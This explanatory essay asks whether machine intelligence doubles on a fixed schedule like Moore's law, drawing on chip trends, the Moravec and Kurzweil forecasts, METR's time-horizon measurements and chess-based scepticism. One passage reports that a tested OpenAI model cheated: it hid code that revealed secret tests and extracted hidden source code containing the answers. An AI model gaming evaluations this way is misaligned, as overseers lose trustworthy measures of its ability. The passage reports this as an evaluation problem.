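# Whether machine intelligence grows on a fixed exponential schedule like computing hardware

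## Moore's law and what it would mean for intelligence to double

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many of them wired together. The law is named after Gordon Moore, an American engineer who co-founded the chip maker Intel. People now use the term loosely for any technology that improves by the same factor at regular intervals.

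Some forecasters expect machine intelligence to double at a fixed interval for as long as the trend lasts. Others answer that only the chips and money behind AI double, that intelligence has no unit in which to measure a doubling, or that machine minds will differ too much from human ones to be measured on the same scale. Still others expect AI systems that improve AI to progress faster than any fixed schedule. The comparison with chips is a good place to start because Moore's original law was narrower than many people assume, and its doubling interval changed within ten years.

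### What Moore observed

Moore (1965) wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* while directing research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker. He wanted to persuade the readers of a trade magazine that chips would make electronics cheap, and he based his argument on how the cost per component changes with the number of components on a chip. Adding components (transistors, resistors and so on) at first lowers the cost of each, because they share the same silicon and package. Beyond a certain number, the cost per component rises because more of the chips are faulty. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip. That number had been roughly doubling every year, so Moore projected that it would reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

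Moore described a doubling in the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, not in speed or "computer power". His evidence was slight. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of Moore's article, he drew his line through five points from 1959 to 1964.

The trend nevertheless continued, and ten years later Moore (1975) analyzed its sources in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. The number of components per chip had doubled every year since 1959, an increase of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to clever designers, who had learned to fill the surface with components and waste less of it on isolation and wiring. He expected further design improvements to contribute at most another factor of four, so he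 predicted a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. His figures support this fairly well, since the 640-fold growth from larger chips and finer lines alone, over 16 years, equals a doubling every 1.7 years.

The popular figure of 18 months did not come from Moore, who complained in a 1997 Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore*, "I never said 18 months." In it, he also called the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chip makers knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they worked to do so, and the industry association drew up road maps for keeping to it. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Fairchild and Intel, describes the law as a tool that Moore designed to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could keep the pace only if other companies developed the materials and machines in time, so Moore had reason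 to promote the schedule to them too.

Moore's law was an industry trend and a target, kept going by research spending that Moore estimated in 1997 at $20 to $30 billion a year. No law of nature made transistor counts double, and their doubling doesn't mean that anything else, including machine intelligence, must double too.

### Where chips stand in 2026

The quantities grouped under Moore's law once improved together but no longer do. Density, the number of transistors in a given area, is still rising, but in smaller steps. According to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips, its N7 generation fitted three times as much logic into the same area as N16, N3E about 1.6 times as much as N5, and N2P only about 1.2 times as much as N3E. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* reported that TSMC started volume production of its N3 family in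 2022 and of N2 in the last quarter of 2025. At a gain of 20% every three years, density would take about eleven years to double. One step is weak evidence for a trend, but TSMC promises at most another 10% in chip density from A16, the generation after N2P. Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 By The Numbers* (2026) noted that A16's production date had slipped from late 2026 to 2027.

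Growth in transistor counts per product looks stronger. NVIDIA gives a count of 336 billion for its Rubin processor, while TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300* (2025) gives 208 billion for the previous generation. Both products join two pieces of silicon, each as large as the printing equipment allows, so the counts reflect packaging as well as miniaturisation.

Moore's law has done worst on cost, the point of the 1965 article, and by that criterion it stalled more than a decade ago. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports a finding by Milind Shah of Google that the cost per transistor stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation, which TSMC put into mass production in 2012. The industry analyst Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that it stayed roughly flat through TSMC's N3E process and now rises at N2 and A16.

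A dollar still buys more computing each year. *Chip performance per dollar*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that performance per dollar grew 49% a year between 2023 and the end of 2025. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a doubling time of 2.46 years for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and 2.07 years for those aimed at machine learning. If transistors no longer get cheaper, most of the recent gain presumably comes from designs that get more arithmetic out of each transistor. These figures use the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications, which real workloads do not reach.

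### The doubling formula

A quantity that doubles at a fixed interval follows the formula

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the starting amount, t the time since the start and T the doubling time. Take Moore's projection, with a round 64 components in 1965 and T = 1 year. After ten years the formula gives 64 · 2¹⁰ = 65,536, his 65,000. With T = 2 years it gives 64 · 2⁵ = 2,048. A mistake of one year in the doubling time makes the ten-year forecast wrong by a factor of 32, which is why arguments about AI forecasts so often come down to the value of T.

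A quantity that grows by a factor g each year doubles every T = ln 2 / ln g years, so 49% annual growth (g = 1.49) gives a doubling time of 1.7 years and fivefold annual growth gives 5.2 months. Growth is exponential only if T stays constant. Two measurements of almost anything that rises are enough to calculate a doubling time, so testing for exponential growth requires checking whether the next doubling takes as long as the last.

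### Four shapes of growth

Plots of technological progress use either an ordinary or a logarithmic vertical axis. Equal distances on an ordinary axis represent equal additions, such as 10, 20, 30, while on a logarithmic axis they represent equal multiplications, such as 10, 100, 1,000. The table tracks four made-up quantities that all start at 1.

| Growth | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Ordinary plot | Logarithmic plot |
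|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: adds 0.5 a year | 6 | 11 | 16 | Straight line | Rises ever more slowly |
| Exponential: doubles every 2 years | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 | Steepening curve | Straight line |
| Faster than exponential: doubling time shrinks from 2 years to 6 months | 181 | About 1 million | About 194 billion | Steepens even more abruptly | Bends upward |
| S-shaped: starts by doubling every 2 years, ceiling at 1,000 | 31 | 506 | 970 | Steepens, then levels off | Straight, then levels off |

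The "knee" where an exponential seems to take off on an ordinary plot is an artifact of the axis. When the exponential in the table is plotted to year 30, the first twenty years look flat, but ending the plot at year 20 makes the take-off seem to come ten years sooner. A logarithmic plot removes the knee and makes faster-than-exponential growth easier to spot. Some growth of that kind cannot continue forever, even in theory. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, so the pattern has to end before then.

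No choice of axis helps with the S-curve. The one in the table follows

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/T))

where K is the ceiling. While N is far below K, this is almost exactly the doubling formula. At year 10, after five doublings, the S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 stands at 31.0. With a ceiling of 10,000 it stands at 31.9, and with no ceiling at all at 32. An error of a few per cent in the measurements would hide the difference. By year 16 the gap is plain (204 against 256), but by then the curve has covered a fifth of the way to its ceiling. A good fit to an exponential therefore says very little about how long the exponential will last.

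Short stretches of data can also understate growth. According to Epoch AI, computing power per dollar grew by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. An analyst with only the earlier data would have calculated a doubling time of about twelve years.

Knowing what causes a trend helps in forecasting it. In 1975 the component count was still doubling every year, and the plotted data showed no sign of a slowdown. Moore predicted one because he knew that designers had almost no unused space left to fill on the chip. Knowing the causes can also justify optimism, when a new technique is ready to replace an exhausted one. Moore told an engineering conference in 2003 that "no exponential is forever, but we can certainly delay 'forever'," as InternetNews' *Intel Co-Founder Wants to Delay ‘Forever’* reported.

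### Inputs and outputs

Most of the argument about AI concerns language models, programs that predict how a text continues and can thereby answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. Engineers train them with an automatic procedure that runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the model's predictions.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a system. For a training run, it is the product of four factors, according to a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk: the length of the run, the number of processors, the peak speed of each processor, and the share of the time each one is busy. Only the peak speed depends directly on better chips, so a company can double its compute by buying twice as many of the same chips.

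The growth of AI training compute has not followed the schedule of Moore's law. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for the leading language models at a factor of five a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. Over the same period, the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and computing per dollar has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year. Together these factors give growth of about 5.2 times a year, so companies' increased spending accounts for most of the rise in compute.

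Better algorithms add to this, because they reach the same result with fewer operations. Forecasters account for both using effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer uses five times as much compute as last year, and new methods need only a third of the operations for a given result, effective compute has grown fifteenfold. Last year's methods would have needed fifteen times last year's compute to match the new model, but this does not mean that the new model is fifteen times as capable.

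Chips, money, data, researchers and effective compute are inputs to building an AI system, and the output is what the system can do. Researchers usually measure outputs with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score different systems. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Epoch AI describes that rise as linear.

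On the same dashboard, an input multiplies by five every year while an output rises by a steady 14 points. AI may get linear returns from exponential effort, but these two curves do not establish it, because the shape of the output curve depends on what a point means. A scoring method can turn an exponential into a straight line, just as a logarithmic axis does.

### Three questions in one

The claim that intelligence doubles like transistor counts combines three separate questions, and people who agree on one often disagree on the next.

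Compute has been doubling, but capability may not double with it. Capability might rise in equal steps as compute multiplies, or it might stall or jump. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2014 that AI does not follow Moore's law.

Even if AI capability does double, the doubling time may not stay fixed. Moore revised his own figure from one year to two. AI's doubling time could likewise lengthen as sources of progress run out, or it could shrink if AI systems took over more of the work of improving AI. In either case, a forecast that assumed a constant doubling time would fail, even if it had correctly described every earlier doubling.

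Moore could count the components on a chip. Engineers now have at least three ways to measure how fast chips are improving: density, cost per transistor and computing per dollar. These give different answers, but each has a clear unit. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is unclear what would double. If a new system is ten times faster than the last at finding faults in software but no better at planning a week's work, someone has to decide how much each ability counts before plotting its overall improvement.

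## The case for a steady doubling

Intelligence has no standard unit, so forecasters who expect a steady doubling have tried two substitutes. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil estimated how many calculations per second a human brain performs, then worked out when that much computing would become cheap. Since 2025, most of the argument has relied on task length instead. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people need for the tasks a system can complete, and that time has doubled repeatedly.

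### From the price of computing to a date

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published an early version of the argument in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion calculations a second, then extended the long trend in computing per dollar to find when machines would match it. He predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

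In a 1998 article, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, Moravec explained how to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because roboticists had already written programs that do some of the same work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina took 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions a second, ten times the figure in his book. Good desktop computers of the time managed roughly a billion. Increasing that by a factor of 100,000 takes just under 17 doublings, or about 25 years at 18 months each, so he expected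 cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s.

He also needed a reason to think software would keep up with hardware. From 1960 to 1990, he argued, computers became cheaper, but AI researchers used the savings to buy more of them. A typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second, which he considered less computing power than an insect's nervous system has. When the power available to each program began to grow in the 1990s, the programs improved with it.

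Kurzweil, an American inventor, turned the trend into a general theory in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that each generation of a technology helps people build the next, as when engineers design new chips on computers that contain the old ones. Success also attracts money, which speeds up the work. Progress with any single method follows an S-curve and levels off, but by then another method is ready to take over. Kurzweil counted five such methods in computing (electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits), so he saw Moore's law as only the latest part of a longer trend.

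In the essay, Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of exponential progress, predicted faster-than-exponential growth, in which the doubling time itself shrinks. By his account, computing per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it and every year by 2001. He expected $1,000 to buy the equivalent of one brain, which he put at 20,000 trillion calculations a second, by about 2023. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted machines with human-level intelligence for 2029 and a "singularity", a transformation too deep to see past, for 2045.

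Kevin Kelly replied in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that an exponential curve looks the same at every point, so no date on it is special. He also thought Kurzweil's comparison of neurons with transistors very crude. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) accepted the mathematical point but denied that it mattered. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected machines to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it again doubled three times, from 10 million to 80 million, with far larger consequences.

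Kelly had also cited a chart that extended one of Kurzweil's plots into the future, with time on a logarithmic axis. Kurzweil called the extension invalid. He wrote that a forecaster may extend a straight line only if time is on a linear axis, and even then must check that the technologies behind the trend will not run out. This is a good rule, but people who extend METR's line today often skip that check.

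In reply to the charge of crudeness, Kurzweil said he had estimated the brain's computing needs in four ways, using programs that reproduce what particular brain regions do. The estimates ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and he used the highest. The best feature of his approach is that it tolerates large errors. A factor of 100 is fewer than seven doublings, so it moves the predicted date by about 13 years if computing per dollar doubles every two years.

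The steady doubling covers only hardware, as Kurzweil acknowledged. For the software, he predicted that scientists would work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years. He thought this feasible because the human genome, once compressed, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes, so the brain's design must be far simpler than the finished organ.

Moravec's hardware dates have held up well. In 2003 Virginia Tech spent about $5 million on a supercomputer that ran 10 trillion calculations a second. By 2017, 13 years ahead of Moravec's deadline, a $700 graphics card could do as much. His higher 1998 estimate also looks reasonable. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,600 card with a peak of 83 trillion calculations a second, or roughly 50 trillion per $1,000.

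Kurzweil had expected $1,000 to buy 400 times that amount a year later. Less precise arithmetic, which works for AI models, closes only part of the gap. He had counted on a doubling time of a year or less, but it lengthened to about two years.

The dates Moravec and Kurzweil gave for human-level machines have not yet arrived. Moravec wrote in 1988 that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, and Kurzweil's date of 2029 is three years away. But the hardware in Moravec's first estimate was on sale for years before anyone had software to match. The twenty years Kurzweil allowed for decoding the brain ended in May 2026 with the work far from done, and language models got their abilities from training on text instead. A curve of computing per dollar can show when a certain kind of machine becomes affordable, but not what it can do.

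### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tried to fill that gap by measuring ability directly. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that ordinary benchmarks are poor for tracking trends because AI systems soon reach the top of each test, researchers write a harder one, and nobody can compare scores on the two. METR's 2025 study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put tasks from several tests on one scale according to how long each takes a skilled person.

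The study combined three collections of tasks. The easiest consisted of 66 single steps of software work that each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, is a set of machine-learning research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, added more software tasks. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

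METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new measurements, describes how it measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. When METR lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of staff who tested the task.

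The model then tries each task six times, inside a program that lets it use tools and see the results. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs between 0 and 100%, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Finally, METR plots the horizons of successive models on a logarithmic axis against their release dates.

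The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes a person, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

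A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complicated program, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. To avoid inflating its numbers, METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite. At 80% success its horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers are enough to recover the curve:

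p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(b · log₂(t/h)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(−b · log₂(t/h)). When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the odds are 1 and p is one half.

An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 1.386. Going from 27 minutes to 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) takes log₂(289/27) = 3.42 doublings. The log odds of success therefore fall by 1.386 / 3.42 = 0.405 per doubling. Since e^0.405 is 1.5, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.5.

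The curve has a shallow slope, giving Opus 4.5 a 72% chance of success on a one-hour task and 33% on a 16-hour one. It reaches 99% only for tasks of about seven seconds, but that figure is not a measurement. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

The choice of success rate affects how a single model compares with others more than it affects the trend. Opus 4.5 set a record for time horizon at a 50% success rate, but at 80% it did about as well as older models. If the slope of the curve relating success to task length stayed the same from model to model, the 80% horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon (about one eleventh for Opus 4.5), and both would double at the same rate. METR finds that the two trends are very similar.

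### From minutes to hours

The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives most of the series below in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The values for GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, come directly from METR.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes | |
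| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours | |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is a factor of about 270, or eight doublings in three years. METR does not test every important model, so the series has gaps.

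METR has also revised its values since publication. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction matters when quoting a particular horizon, but it is only a third of a doubling. Over two years of growth, it lengthens a doubling time of 89 days by roughly four days.

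The doubling time depends far more on which models go into the fit. METR's original estimate was 207 days, about seven months, for models from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) revised the suite in January 2026 and found doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The last column of this table projects each rate forward from a five-hour horizon in November 2025, roughly that of Opus 4.5.

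| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Projected horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 42 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 115 hours |

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had to choose among these rates in January for her 2026 forecasts. Extending the long-run trend gave just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for some acceleration and forecast 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative, although she did not take the 12 hours literally.

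### Why the highest readings are unreliable

Her caution was justified, because METR can locate a model's 50% point only if the model both solves and fails enough tasks. Suppose a model solves 60% of the 16-hour tasks in a suite, and its curve has the same slope as Opus 4.5's. Its odds of success are 1.5 to 1, which at that slope puts its horizon one doubling above 16 hours, at 32 hours. If it solves 70%, the odds are 2.3 to 1, and the horizon is about two doublings above 16 hours, at 68 hours.

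METR's original suite of 170 tasks had 14 that take humans eight hours or more, and the January revision has 31 out of 228. With 31 tasks, the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate is about three tasks. Cotra points out that the human times for many of the longest tasks are guesses, so their position on the scale is also uncertain.

This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

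GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, made matters worse by cheating. In one case it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests for the task. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR (2026) then calculated the horizon in three ways:

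| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the run left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

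The gap between the lowest and highest values is at least 4.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, a decision about scoring changes the estimate by about 20 months of progress. METR considered none of the three values robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That may well be correct, but a result that METR had to use the trend to interpret can't count as evidence for the trend.

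Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, thought the talk of a broken chart was overdone. He argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite is nearly exhausted only at a 50% success rate, and that plenty of room remains at 80%. He has a point. The technology writer Ramez Naam, who argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work are far shorter, puts Mythos at about four hours on METR's 80% scale, and METR has many more tasks of that length. But four hours is only two doublings below 16, so at 131 days per doubling, the stricter standard would extend the suite's useful life by about nine months.

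### Longer tasks and independent checks

METR instead changed the test in an update of 20 November 2026, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. The reported doubling time is about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which falls between the two faster rates from January. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their work *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

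Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable systems, but timing people on them is expensive. It is easy enough to pay several engineers to spend an afternoon on the same problem, but much harder to pay them to spend months on it. As the tasks get longer, the scale relies more on estimates of how long the work would take.

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exact, even where it comes from a few attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in these times matter by carrying the uncertainty through the whole calculation. None of its variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

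The horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. AI wrote nearly all the code for this analysis, so the results deserve some caution, but the pattern makes sense. An error that changes every human time by the same factor changes every horizon by that factor too, which moves the whole line on a logarithmic plot up or down without changing its slope.

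An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks. If so, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR recorded, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. Testing this would require data METR had not released.

METR's fit assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), the statistician William Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the shape of the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but climbs at a nearly steady rate elsewhere. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes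 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

Leading models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1, which made some of the growth in that period easier to achieve. The same is true of part of the growth behind METR's 89-day doubling time, since that fit starts in 2024. But the easy stretch cannot explain the faster growth after o1, when every gain was harder to achieve. Horizons doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, then every 3.4 months from o1, at 40 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. Even if the horizon for Opus 4.6 were five hours, the bottom of its interval, the later doublings would have taken less than five months each.

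### How steady the doubling has been

Growth in time horizons has been close to exponential for several years. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fit much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises faster than any exponential. METR rejects an S-curve for now because it has seen no slowdown. It has also found exponential trends in fields outside its main suite, though at very different absolute levels.

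The record is against a fixed doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. Doubling every seven months from there would have given just under four hours by spring 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and even the bottom of its interval, 8.5 hours, is more than twice the projected figure. Noise at the top of the suite does not explain a gap that large.

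Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in several measures of capability, including its own index, around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. These measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Those fields therefore suit reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Progress may not have sped up in fields where answers are harder to check.

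Competition gives some reason to expect the trend to continue. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, which compares METR's chart with Moore's law, reports that AI companies compete to beat one another's time horizons and spend enormous sums on data centres, hoping to keep the curve going. Chip makers did much the same once Moore's curve became their target. Having a target can sustain a trend, but it also encourages developers to train for the kind of task the chart measures.

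The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, put growth at about ten times a year, up from about three before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute spending. While that share was small, developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total budget. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November is longer than the 89 days reported in January, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they cannot show whether the slowdown has begun.

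## The case that inputs double and intelligence does not

Few measures of AI ability have doubled repeatedly, as METR's time horizon has. Most rise in roughly equal steps while the compute, data and money behind them multiply. Sceptics of exponential progress consider this the normal pattern. They think each further step in ability requires several times the inputs of the one before, so exponential growth in inputs produces only steady progress.

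### Kelly's question to the researchers

Kevin Kelly argued in *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI* (2014) that AI was improving steadily but not exponentially. While researching an article on commercial AI, he had asked people in the field whether its performance was improving exponentially. They could point to exponential growth in processors, computing cycles and training data, but not in the intelligence of the resulting systems. Kelly wrote that this was partly because nobody had a way to measure intelligence. Researchers did have tests for particular skills such as speech recognition, but systems were approaching zero errors on those tests, leaving little room for improvement. He found no measure of intelligence that was doubling, and thought the steady pace left decades to adapt.

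Without a measure of intelligence, Kelly couldn't know that it was failing to double. METR has since produced a measure of ability that does double, the length of software tasks AI can complete, though Kelly could fairly reply that this isn't intelligence.

His point about inputs has lasted better, as has his passing concession that the usefulness of AI might be growing exponentially even if its intelligence was not. He compared AI to electricity, for which people found more and more uses during the twentieth century although the electricity itself did not get much better.

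### Sixty years of computer chess

Chess has the kind of scale that Kelly lacked. Players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the share of points each player will win. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent is expected to win 64% of the points in their games.

In January 2018, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten plotted these ratings for chess programs since the 1980s in a series of posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. The result was a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, although both the hardware and the algorithms had improved exponentially. In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he put the gain at about 50 points a year, but acknowledged that rescaling the ratings would turn the line into an exponential and that chess skill has a ceiling.

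*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) covers chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Their ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year, while the computing power they used grew by 38% a year. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. At 38% a year, a tenfold increase takes about seven years, so growth in computing power would account for about 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year.

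A chess program searches through possible moves and replies, and the number of positions multiplies with every move. If each player always had ten options, searching four moves ahead would mean checking 10,000 positions, and six moves ahead a million. Ten times the computing power would let such a program search one move further. If each extra move adds about the same number of rating points, the program's rating rises with the logarithm of computing power.

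Thompson and his co-authors attribute 88% of the variation in chess performance to computing power, which is probably too much. A study they cite found that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat him, needed a supercomputer that checked 200 million positions a second. Algorithms and hardware improved over the same decades, so a simple correlation between computing power and performance includes some of the gains from better algorithms. This strengthens the sceptics' case, because if ten times the computing power by itself adds fewer than 242 points, returns diminish even faster.

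The pattern also appears outside chess. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with gains of 246 Elo points in the board game Go, a third of a degree in the accuracy of three-day weather forecasts, and 6.7 points on a 100-point scale for predicting the shapes of proteins.

### Felten's equation

Felten wanted to test the mathematician I. J. Good's older argument that once a machine was more intelligent than any person, it could design even better machines, which would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten had already dismissed a literal singularity, in which the doubling time shrinks to zero, because almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The chess record made him doubt that machine intelligence would grow even exponentially.

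Suppose that designing machines is like playing chess, so that multiplying a designer's intelligence adds only a fixed amount to its performance as a designer. If I stands for intelligence, t for time and k for a constant, then

dI/dt = k · ln I

To solve this, divide both sides by ln I and integrate. The right-hand side becomes kt. The left-hand side has no simple formula, but ln I changes so slowly when I is large that the integral comes close to I / ln I. That gives

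I ≈ kt · ln I

Taking logarithms, ln I equals ln(kt) plus ln(ln I), and the second term is small beside the first. Replacing ln I with ln(kt) gives Felten's result:

I ≈ kt · ln(kt)

Felten's curve grows barely faster than a straight line. With k = 1, it grows 15-fold between t = 100 and t = 1,000, while a straight line through zero grows tenfold. Something that doubled every 100 units of time would grow 512-fold over the same period. Each doubling of Felten's curve also takes longer than the one before. Starting from t = 100, the first takes 78 units of time and the second takes 142.

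The result depends on the logarithm in the first equation. If the rate of improvement were proportional to the square root of I, intelligence would grow with the square of time, and if it were proportional to I itself, growth would be exponential. Felten found it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess, but wrote of the comparison, "We can't know for sure." He left it to people who predict an explosion to explain why machine design would not have them.

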